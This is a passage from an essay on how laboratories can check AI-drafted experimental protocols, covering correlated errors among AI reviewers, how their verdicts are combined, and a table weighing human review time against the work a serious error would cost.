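All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all miss fewer than one. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on two other sets of items the best model beat the vote. For people who labeled the same sets of items, Kohli reports an equivalent number between 4.0 and 5.8.

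The items were often ambiguous, and some of the models date from 2024, so the exact number won't carry over to protocols. Some protocol errors are unambiguous, such as making master mix for 20 tubes when there are 24 samples. But a second team got a similar result with different models and tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models judging which of two answers was better were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated between two models that differed only in the random seed used in training (0.36 to 0.39) than between different models on average (0.24).

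A laboratory should avoid using the same model to write a draft and to check it. A model that treats 68 °C as a normal annealing temperature when writing the draft will probably accept that temperature when checking it.

These results seem to clash with Litvak's test on psychology papers, where several AI systems together found 93 of 100 planted errors and the best one alone found 71. The results differ because the studies combined the answers differently. Kohli took a majority vote, which discards an error that only one model reports. Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it. Reviewers want the second method because extra checkers are meant to catch errors that the others miss, though it gives reviewers more comments to read.

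Scientists should give little weight to agreement among the models, whether the models approve a protocol or reject it. "Approved by nine AI reviewers" sounds like overwhelming evidence, and a tired scientist could easily take it as permission to stop reading. If the software shows any of the models' findings, it should show where they disagreed.

### Spending the most time where a miss costs most

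No laboratory can have two specialists spend an uninterrupted hour on every draft. Gusev and Bernal Neira say they can't yet answer how much checking each kind of result needs. For protocols, a laboratory can at least start by considering how serious a failure would be.

Suppose again that 2% of drafts contain a serious error and that a 12-minute review catches 60% of them. An error in a PCR draft wastes 4 hours, so an unreviewed draft wastes an average of 0.02 × 4 hours, or 4.8 minutes. The review saves 60% of that, or about 2.9 minutes. The table gives the same calculation for longer experiments. For the second reader's contribution, it uses the 12 and 24 extra errors caught per 100.

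| Experiment | Work lost to a serious error | Average saving from one reader | Extra saving from a second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | 4 hours | 3 minutes | About 1 minute |
| Cell culture | 40 hours | 29 minutes | 6 to 12 minutes |
| Month-long study | 160 hours | 115 minutes | 23 to 46 minutes |

On these figures, a 12-minute review of an ordinary PCR draft takes more time than it saves. For the cell culture protocol, one careful reader is well worth the time, and a second saves about as much time as they spend if the two work independently. The month-long study justifies two readers whether or not they work independently.

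The PCR result depends heavily on the error rate. At 10%, the review would save 14 minutes and be worth doing. Reviewers should therefore read a draft carefully when errors may be more likely, such as when the AI has just adapted the method or in the first few drafts after a model update. For other drafts, calculating the volumes and checking a fixed list of required controls takes seconds, and the scientist who sets up the tubes will see the protocol again at the bench.

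Hours of lost work are also a poor measure of some failures. Leaving out a no-template control wastes no time on the day, but someone may later build three months of experiments on a contaminated result. Protocols that use irreplaceable patient samples, or two chemicals that react dangerously, belong at the top of the list however short they are. Whoever sorts the protocols should ask whether anyone would notice a failed run, as well as what would be lost.

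Sorting protocols by the request is safer than sorting them by the draft, because a draft with a dangerous mistake can look routine. The scientist knows before the AI writes anything that, for example, the cells are irreplaceable.

Sorting won't make errors more common among the important drafts, so reviewers will still face long runs of clean ones, but they will have fewer drafts to read and more time for each. The laboratory should also keep reviewing some of the cheap protocols. If it runs 600 PCR drafts a year and fully reviews a random 60, a 2% rate of serious errors would put only one or two in the sample, too few to measure the rate. But if an update raised the rate to 20%, the sample would contain about 12, and even a reviewer who caught half of them would notice the change.
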